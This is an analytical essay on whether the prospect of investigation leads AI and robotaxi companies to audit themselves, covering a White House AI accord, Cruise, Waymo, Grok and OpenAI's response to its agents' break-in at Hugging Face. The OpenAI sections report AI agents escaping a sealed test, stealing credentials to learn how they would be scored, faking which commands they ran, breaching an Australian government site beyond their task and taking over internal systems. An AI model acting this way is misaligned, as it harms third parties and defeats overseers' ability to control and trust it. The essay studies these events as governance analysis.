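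The text makes a mild threat that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But a law would apply to the whole industry, including companies that had kept their promises. Each company would therefore pay the full cost of its own audits but share the benefit of avoiding a law with its competitors, so it might be tempted to leave the auditing to them. This temptation is weaker among six signatories than it would be among thousands of factories, since one company's failure could be enough to bring in the law. The threat of an investigation gives each company a more direct reason to audit itself, because the company that failed to do so would suffer the consequences.

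None of the four layers requires a company to tell the public or a regulator what it finds. A developer could keep every promise in the accord, discover a serious failure, repair it and report it only to its own board. The earlier model predicts this kind of quiet repair.

The external auditor may not change this much. The accord's auditors will be contractors, and Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) warn in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* that contracted auditors may cater to their clients' interests, a risk they call "audit washing". The board committee is some protection, since an auditor that reports to independent directors has less need to please the managers whose work it checks. How much depends on who can dismiss the auditor, which the four layers don't specify.

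The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the six companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance by that day, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

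As of early December 2026, no deadline has passed, so there is no record of compliance to judge. After the deadlines, the record will mostly show whether companies have set up the promised arrangements. Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and have no results for a year. Some promises may also require little change. Anthropic had already agreed to give METR access to its records, and the accord accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor.

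Three signatories had disclosed incidents before they signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's language about hacking to four cases reported by Anthropic and to testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The accord can't have prompted the searches behind those disclosures. More likely, the disclosures helped bring about the accord.

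Later audits will also be hard to attribute to the accord. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the day after the signing that the Federal Trade Commission, which has compulsory powers, was preparing to investigate AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The government's task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That date falls in early February 2027, days after the last of the accord's deadlines. A company that starts an audit this winter could be responding to the accord, the FTC investigation or the task force's report.

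It may still be possible to compare the accord's six signatories with Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord. If the six build internal audit teams much faster, that would be some evidence that the promise itself matters, although the six include the companies with the most recent incidents, which could also prompt them to build such teams.

### Who finds the failures that become public

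*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined who found 480 AI failures from 2020 to 2026. The organisations involved detected 24 of them (5%) through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the other 456 to light.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends largely on news coverage, so they don't show that companies find only one failure in twenty. Anyone can submit a link to a report of an AI system causing harm, and editors decide whether it qualifies and which reports describe the same event. The database therefore leaves out failures that companies find and repair quietly, while almost every failure found by a journalist already has an article that someone can submit.

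The percentage could be very misleading. Suppose companies find 600 failures and outsiders find another 240. If 2% of the companies' discoveries and 95% of the outsiders' reach the press, the database gets 12 from companies and 228 from outsiders. Companies would then account for 5% of the failures in the database, even though they found 71%. The database would show the same 5% if companies had found only 12 failures and published them all. Neither percentage includes failures that nobody has found.

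Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably misses incidents that companies resolve internally. Their selection of records may have widened this gap. They started with 1,365 records and removed those that were too old or not relevant, including cases of deliberate misuse and scams, which made sense for a study of systems that fail in ordinary use. But AI developers regularly publish reports about hackers and fraudsters they have caught using their models, so the excluded cases may well include many that companies found first.

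The 480 incidents cover organisations that use AI as well as companies that develop it. An employer that buys a hiring tool may have no staff who could monitor it. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to frontier developers, which have the logs and the engineers to read them.

Mumtaz and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, for which they checked each incident for signs of the monitoring that the European Union's AI Act requires after a system is in use. Among incidents that organisations detected themselves, 87.5% met the requirement at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the rest. They take this as a reason to make internal monitoring the first priority, but warn that organisations that monitor may simply be better run.

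More fundamentally, the comparison is nearly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues used software to look for two signs of monitoring: certain keywords in the reports and the way the incident was detected. An incident detected by internal monitoring therefore already has one of the two signs, so we should expect most such incidents to qualify. The Act was adopted only in June 2024, so organisations in the earlier cases could not have been following it. A news report that doesn't mention monitoring is also weak evidence that there was none.

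The 456 incidents show that outsiders can find failures without a company's help, and a threat of investigation is believable only if they can. Because the total number of failures is unknown, the incidents don't show how likely outsiders are to find any particular one.

Outsiders could better estimate how much companies find by discovering failures independently and then checking how many the company already knew about. If an inspector found 50 failures in a random sample of a developer's test records, and the developer's own files already listed 20 of them, the developer would be catching about 40% of what the inspector could detect. The external auditors that the six companies have promised to hire might be able to do this, if their contracts let them see both the test records and the files.

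## Cases in which a regulator moved first: Cruise, Waymo and Grok

No agency checks whether the companies that signed the White House accord keep their promises. Companies that run driverless taxis have more to fear, because regulators can demand their records and, in some states, take away their permits. Regulators investigated two of these companies, Cruise and Waymo, after their cars behaved dangerously. They also investigated X and xAI after xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent. The public already knew about the failure in each case, so these cases are better evidence of how companies respond under pressure than of whether pressure makes them look for failures nobody has noticed.

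### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The taxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. According to Cruise's summary, the engineering firm Exponent later found that the software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact, which made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

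Cruise's staff learned about the dragging within hours. A director told colleagues about it at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew before the company briefed regulators later that morning. These details come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate robotaxis.

The employees who briefed the regulators did not mention the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and then answer questions, but the internet connection was poor and the regulators did not ask about the dragging. In the briefing for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it.

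NHTSA opened an inquiry into Cruise's cars on 16 October. Eight days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. The department said that Cruise had failed to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and that it had learned of the dragging only from another agency.

Cruise responded differently to the two agencies. When NHTSA warned that an inquiry was coming, Cruise's staff prepared to call such inquiries "punitive" and to question the motives behind this one. The day after the suspension, Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. Within about a week, Cruise had also stopped driverless service in every city and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

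Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that Cruise's leaders neglected to give regulators a full account of the accident because they were too intent on correcting early news stories that blamed the taxi for all of it. It also blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

The written reports were as incomplete as the briefings. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left most of the reporting to a paralegal, and its first two reports omitted the dragging. The third included it after GM pressed for a fuller account, although one of Cruise's lawyers had argued that a fuller account wasn't necessary.

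Quinn Emanuel nevertheless concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours of the first briefing, and the firm thought it implausible that employees would then hide it from another agency.

When the report came out in January 2024, Cruise had offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle a case that could have cost it $1.5m (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5m over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December.

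The two federal fines came to $2m, which is small for a company owned by GM. Cruise had already lost its California permits and its chief executive, and had cut 24% of its staff.

### Waymo

On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo stopped for a school bus in Atlanta and then drove around it while students were getting off. A media report prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought there had probably been earlier incidents, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

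Waymo already had some evidence of the problem, according to its own chronology in the recall notice it later had to file, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On the day of the Atlanta incident, Waymo's routine monitoring picked up a car that had slowed for a school bus and then driven on too soon. This may have been the same event, though the two descriptions don't quite match.

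In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events and traced it to an August software update. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so it sometimes classified a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the way and needing to move.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up a car that passed a school bus |
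| 17 October | NHTSA opens its inquiry |
| October, day not given | Waymo's engineers find the software fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school hours |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo plans a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to recall the software |

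The monitoring is the closest thing to an internal audit in these three cases, since Waymo was checking its cars routinely and did not yet know about this fault. The September event happened almost four weeks before NHTSA opened its inquiry, so the inquiry can't explain why the monitoring picked it up. The inquiry may have hurried the engineers' analysis, but Waymo's chronology doesn't say when in October that analysis began. NHTSA had also contacted Waymo about the Atlanta incident before opening the inquiry.

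The regulator's influence is clearer in Waymo's decision to issue a recall. On 30 October, Waymo decided to repair the fault and began to study how much risk it posed, but did not yet commit to a recall. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether the company would file one (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to file one.

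By then every affected car already had the new software, so the recall did not change the cars, but it put the fault on the public record. NHTSA's question therefore probably led Waymo to disclose the fault formally, after the company had found and repaired it for other reasons. Waymo's own study of the risk could also have led it to disclose the fault, and the school district in Austin, Texas, was also pressing the company that week.

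The district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates would solve the problem. Waymo didn't finish installing the updates until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may have had the old software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, but had no power to make it do so. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

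The incomplete fix suggests that Waymo had found a real fault but not the only one. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May 2025. That was three months before the update that Waymo blamed. In Austin, the violations continued after the recall.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, gives this account. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the mistake was not unique to Waymo, but correcting the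 software's reasoning about blocked buses could not have prevented this incident.

An Austin school official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and none of the school bus incidents involved a collision. Both could be right, since a fleet whose cars all run the same software can have a lower rate of violations than human drivers and still repeat the same mistake.

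On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean there were no violations, since the September event that Waymo's own monitoring detected didn't lead to a citation.

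NHTSA has also asked for the information needed to judge how well Waymo checks itself. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent the day after Waymo decided on the recall, asked how the company had first learned of each incident and requested the start date, findings and drafts of every related internal investigation. A company that doesn't answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139m.

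School buses in Austin carry cameras, so NHTSA could compare Waymo's answers with an independent count of violations. This would give a rough estimate of how many failures Waymo's monitoring misses. Few outsiders could check a frontier AI developer this way, because the developer's own logs are often the only record.

### Grok

Grok drew a global backlash in January 2026 after it started undressing people in photographs at the request of users of X, Elon Musk's social media platform. Researchers said some of the images appeared to show children. The Associated Press (2026) reported in February that the company had restricted Grok somewhat but that European authorities weren't satisfied.

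By then X faced inquiries in Europe and the United States. Ireland's data protection regulator was investigating under European Union privacy law, which allows large fines, and EU officials had a separate case under the bloc's rules for online platforms. Britain's privacy and media regulators had also opened investigations. French prosecutors had raided X's Paris offices and summoned Musk for questioning. The California Attorney General's office, which later subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, had announced an investigation in January.

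X did not reply to the Associated Press's request for comment. The restrictions on Grok were its visible response, and they are weak evidence of what the company did internally. It could have investigated carefully before introducing them, or only blocked the requests that were causing trouble.

Grok's replies were publicly visible, so anyone could establish without X's help that it was making these images. X's records matter for other questions, such as whether anyone had tested the feature for this kind of abuse and whether managers ignored a warning. The answers to those questions could also do X the most legal harm.

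A frank answer is riskier for X because the company would be confessing to regulators in several jurisdictions at once, and none of them can promise leniency on behalf of the French prosecutors. Even if every regulator offered a large reduction in penalties, X's lawyers might still advise it to write down as little as possible.

### Whether the power to suspend explains the difference

These three cases are well known because regulators acted and reporters followed what happened, so they can't show how often a regulator's action leads a company to investigate itself. They can still help explain why Cruise hired outsiders and published an embarrassing report.

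The suspension is the obvious explanation for Cruise's decision to commission an investigation. A company under inquiry can keep operating while it argues, as Waymo did when it rejected Austin's request, but a suspended company cannot carry passengers until it satisfies the agency. It therefore has good reason to pay for an investigation that the agency might believe. Cruise's behaviour supports this explanation, since it complained about NHTSA's inquiry but hired Quinn Emanuel a day after losing its permits.

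But the suspension came with an accusation that Cruise had withheld information. Cruise's engineers could explain why the car had moved, but they couldn't credibly settle who had told the regulators what. Companies usually hire lawyers for that kind of dispute, and Cruise might have done so after an equally public accusation without a suspension. Waymo's fault raised mainly technical questions, which its engineers were well placed to answer. In Cruise's case, the pedestrian's severe injuries and GM's influence as majority owner probably also mattered.

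Waymo's case shows that a company may investigate and repair a fault even if it has not lost its permits. The suspension therefore better explains why Cruise brought in outsiders than why it investigated at all. Cruise's publication of the report was not entirely voluntary either, because on 12 January 2024 a judge at the utilities commission had ordered the company to file it by the end of the month. Cruise released it five days before that deadline.

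The threat of suspension did much less than the suspension itself to make Cruise investigate its dealings with regulators. California could have suspended Cruise's permits at any time in the three weeks after the accident, and on 16 October officials accused the company of misleading them. Yet on 23 October, after a consultant had warned that suspension was coming, a senior executive assured Cruise's chief lawyer that there was "[n]o indication whatsoever" of it. The threat could not work while Cruise's executives didn't take it seriously. An agency that wants a company to investigate itself before the agency acts would have to say plainly what will happen, and when, if the company doesn't.

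### Whether a commissioned report is written to learn or to defend

According to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024), Cruise paid for the Quinn Emanuel report, and GM hoped that admitting to poor leadership would help get the robotaxis back on the road. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and the firm marked the report as protected by attorney–client privilege.

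The scope of the two reviews limited what Cruise could learn. Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials and the media about one accident, and left the safety of the cars to engineers. Exponent examined the technical causes of the same accident. Neither firm was asked to find out whether Cruise had withheld information about other accidents, although regulators had good reason to wonder about that after this one.

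Quinn Emanuel also heard mostly one side, because it did not interview any regulators. An analyst at the utilities commission swore that, in a phone call on 3 October, Cruise had not offered to show her the video. A Cruise employee said he had offered. Quinn Emanuel never asked the analyst about this. It accepted the employee's account because internal messages supported it, and it may well have been right.

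Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel unlimited access to its employees and documents, but the firm lost some witnesses because of the job cuts in December. In October, before hiring the firm, Cruise had interviewed remote operators in Arizona who handled the first reports of accidents. According to the interviewer's notes, one said that you could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. The firm learned of these two operators only after the cuts. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

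Still, Quinn Emanuel's report included much that a purely defensive one would have left out. It quoted an employee's text message that "our leaders have failed us", and described staff as relieved that the Department of Motor Vehicles had apparently not noticed the dragging. One reportedly said that they had "dodged a bullet". This evidence reflected badly on Cruise, and regulators could not easily have found it without the company's cooperation.

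Quinn Emanuel's report is more trustworthy on what Cruise's employees knew and did than on why they did it, because intent was where Cruise faced the greatest legal risk. Less than a year after it came out, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission doesn't strictly contradict Quinn Emanuel, which had said only that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead, and had concentrated on the oral briefings. But the firm knew that Cruise's written reports were incomplete, and its findings would have left readers with a much milder view of those reports than the prosecutors took.

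Waymo's chronology contains much less that could embarrass the company. It fills under a page of a standard form and mentions neither NHTSA's inquiry nor the complaints from Austin, so a reader could easily think that Waymo had recalled the software on its own initiative. The Austin letter and NHTSA's email give a fuller account, and both are public because NHTSA put them in its case file.

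## OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in: which pressure came before which review

OpenAI started reviewing the Hugging Face break-in before any authority had publicly opened a formal investigation of it. Regulators had already acted when Cruise hired its lawyers and when Waymo decided on its recall, so OpenAI's record is a better test of whether the prospect of an investigation alone is enough to make a developer audit itself.

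In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It meant the test to run in a sealed environment, but the AI agents taking it got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test. They took passwords and some private data, although IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. No human had told the agents to do this, and nobody at OpenAI connected them to the break-in until 20 July.

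| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed odd agent activity | |
| 27 June | Staff looked into an alert and let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Opened a security incident | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 20–21 July | Linked the break-in to its own models and said so | |
| 24–25 July | Promised a technical report | AI executives and Hugging Face demanded details |
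| 28 July | Said a broader review had found other cases | |
| 29 July | Let METR and Redwood Research in | METR and Redwood began work on site |
| 3 August | | Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI |
| Mid-August | Found a June intrusion into an Australian government site | |
| 20 August | | Alabama issued a subpoena |
| 26 August | Published its technical report | METR and Redwood published theirs |
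| 4–5 September | Admitted it had not disclosed an earlier episode | Uninvited researchers published that episode |
| Early September | | California's investigation became public |
| 10 September | Notified Australia | |
| 30 September | | The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry became public |
| October | Dismissed three safety researchers | California issued a subpoena |
| 16 November | | California sued |

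The dates given for outsiders' actions are mostly when the public learned of them. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had begun work on its inquiry before 30 September, and OpenAI may have heard about some of these inquiries before the public did.

### Seven weeks of warnings

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the agents' behaviour in May and June, so those weeks give some idea of how the company acted when it faced little outside pressure.

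In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should have been able to do neither. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents that had turned a software package server into a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI disclosed both events in its technical report of 26 August.

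By 5 July the agents had disabled the server, and staff found signs that somebody had taken control of it. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' passwords and told the software's maker about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI had repaired the server without working out what the agents were doing. It says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although the staff on call had identified it eight days earlier. A proper search at that point would have shown what the company discovered later, that on 26 May agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face.

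This fits the theory that companies look less hard when no outsider is likely to catch them. But it also fits ordinary confusion between teams, and as far as the staff knew, the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own equipment. OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame it deserves. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, that they "should have" done so.

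### How OpenAI made the link

The day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI made contact, but only as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a new alert showed agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and staff began shutting down the tests. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they called Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

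The 15 attorneys general wrote in their letter of 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) that OpenAI worked out that it was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement that its own security team discovered the activity. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete, since OpenAI's own alarm started the investigation and Hugging Face's evidence confirmed the link.

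The alarm went off because agents were attacking OpenAI, so it would have gone off even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. OpenAI's staff would then have found the same credentials and probably made the same call. A company will investigate an attack on its own network, so the threat of outside investigation isn't needed to explain the first review.

The threat of exposure does much more to explain why OpenAI told the public within a day. By then Hugging Face had a server name that pointed to OpenAI, and the FBI had Hugging Face's report, so the story had almost no chance of staying secret. OpenAI's statement still counts as self-disclosure, though barely, because no one else had named the company first.

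In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins suspected another motive, calling OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The statement did invite security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models, and it ended with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. A desire for publicity may explain the tone, but OpenAI would have had to say something that week even with nothing to promote.

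### Legal duties and inquiries still to come

Reporting laws probably explain little of this. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the European duties that would cover such an incident don't apply until August 2027. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, also has a reporting rule, but OpenAI gave its first public account sooner than a legal deadline would normally require.

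OpenAI also had a more specific obligation under a binding 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who cleared the company's restructuring in return. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI said in its first statement that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee.

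Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". That engagement could range from following the news to calling OpenAI's lawyers. Either way, OpenAI's managers must have known in July that an official who could enforce an agreement against them would take an interest.

OpenAI was already under investigation before the break-in. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on 12 June, days after it filed for a share offering. That subpoena can't have been about the break-in, but it makes it hard to believe that OpenAI handled the break-in without thinking about prosecutors. The order of events shows that no publicly known formal investigation of the break-in caused the first review, though OpenAI may have been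 expecting one.

### From a statement to a technical report

OpenAI's first statement promised more details when the investigation was complete. On 24 July, after other AI executives publicly demanded a fuller explanation, a spokesperson promised a technical report "for everyone" but gave no date. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident the day before. Reuters reported that same day, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had failed to notice the hacking for a week.

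Delangue added to the pressure on 25 July. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he said he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100m worth of computing power for cyber defences.

These demands came too late to have prompted the investigation, but they probably influenced how much OpenAI published. Over eight days, OpenAI went from promising more details to promising a full report, and then a separate assessment by outsiders. At that time, only journalists, rival executives and the victim were known to be asking for this. The 15 attorneys general wrote on 3 August, after METR's first visit.

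The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop running tests like the one that had led to the break-in. OpenAI had already blocked that test on 20 July, and on 25 July it had stopped all training of the research model that did most of the hacking. It also paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Pausing was expensive, and the attorneys general had not asked for it. OpenAI seems to have acted more out of worry about its models than about investigators, though a company worried about both would have done the same.

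Alabama issued its subpoena six days before OpenAI published the technical report. OpenAI had been promising the report for a month and could hardly have written more than 30 pages of detailed reconstruction in six days, so the subpoena didn't prompt the report.

Legal risk may have affected the report's contents. It covers what the agents did and how OpenAI would contain them in future. It doesn't explain why warnings in May and June went unheeded, which OpenAI said it was still reviewing separately. The security company CrowdStrike checked the findings, but according to the report, the outside experts were hired to assist OpenAI's lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep an investigation's working papers under legal privilege. On the day the report was published, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to things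 that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

The International Criminal Court's record suggested that a self-run investigation would stall once it reached the decisions of the people in charge. OpenAI published a detailed account of its agents' behaviour within six weeks but postponed the account of its managers' behaviour. The delay may be innocent, since engineers can reconstruct events from logs faster than anyone can interview staff fairly, but the account of managers' behaviour could do OpenAI more legal harm.

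### What METR and Redwood could see

On 29 July two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, started work at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

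They read the transcripts of about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The three outsiders improved on OpenAI's account. OpenAI had said in July that its models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored, to avoid being caught cheating. After the outsiders pointed out gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI provided a more complete set for their last visit.

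In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they really ran. All the cases they saw were small, but a developer that audits itself by searching its logs could miss the behaviour it is looking for if it takes such records at face value.

The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set seven questions and a period that ended on 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The scope excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour during training, their later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network, OpenAI's investigation process and its plans to prevent a repeat. Redwood Research (2026) confirms that the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack.

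OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The three state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

Critics thought three people were too few to investigate an incident this large and objected to the choice of dates. They also asked why no outsider had examined the takeover of OpenAI's own network, which was arguably as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators themselves acknowledge that they had too much material to analyze without relying heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, and that their data was missing a small part of the relevant activity.

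They are also unusually frank about their incentives. They knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR took no fee, but it wants to be invited again, which can have much the same effect as a hired auditor's wish to keep a client.

In OpenAI's favour, it let the three outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, though no known legal duty required it to. Wijk and colleagues found its staff very forthcoming. OpenAI's technical report also covers the periods that the outsiders could not examine, but they did not see it before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. The public therefore has independent evidence about how the agents behaved during one week in July, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account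 of how the company behaved before and after that week.

### The wider search

On 28 July OpenAI said it was also reviewing "broader activity" by its models and had found a few accounts on other services that agents had used in other tests. This wider review was the closest OpenAI's response came to an internal audit.

OpenAI's review had begun before the attorneys general wrote on 3 August, so no publicly known official demand started it. Later demands may well have kept it going. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve records of any earlier intrusion by its models. The Alabama Attorney General then demanded, in requests 11 and 12 of *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), every document about other cases in which OpenAI's agents had used credentials on public services or broken into a system. According to The Next Web, the response was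 due on 14 September with a notarised affidavit that OpenAI had concealed nothing. A company can't safely sign such an affidavit without first looking for such cases.

In mid-August the review found that on 18 June a model had got into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the Medicare health scheme. The model's task was only to look up public statistics, but when the site did not provide some of them, it found a way in, ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

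OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later. In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says*, OpenAI says it spent the intervening weeks checking the facts and what information the model had accessed.

That explanation is hard to accept in full. OpenAI went public about Hugging Face a day after making the link, when it understood far less about what had happened. One difference is that Hugging Face already knew about its break-in, while the Australian government seems not to have noticed anything in nearly three months. A company that discloses mainly because it expects to be caught would behave this way. But the Hugging Face attack was larger and more recent, and the stolen credentials might still have worked, so OpenAI had more reason to hurry.

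It isn't clear what prompted the email. It came four days before Alabama's deadline and less than a week after outsiders had embarrassed OpenAI over another undisclosed episode. Either may have contributed, or OpenAI may have sent it because the checks were finished. OpenAI told a victim that might otherwise never have found out, which a company guided only by fear of being caught would have been less likely to do.

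### The investigators nobody invited

The other episode involved DSEwiki, a website for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in a decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts there. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

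The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised to publish within weeks rules for reporting such behaviour by its models. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had known about the posts and kept quiet for weeks.

This is the clearest case in OpenAI's record of an outside investigation changing what the company did. The timing makes another cause unlikely. The researchers had no legal powers and no access to OpenAI's files, but they got the company to talk about a failure it had already found, rather than to look for one. They were also lucky that the agents had left their messages on a site that keeps a public history. No outsider could have reconstructed the message board on OpenAI's own server this way.

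### Faster notices and a longer search

California's formal investigation became public in early September, and Australia set up a task force later that month. On 28 September OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and apologised in it for both the intrusions and its handling of them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October.

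Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company would now tell victims immediately and was searching its test records back to November 2025.

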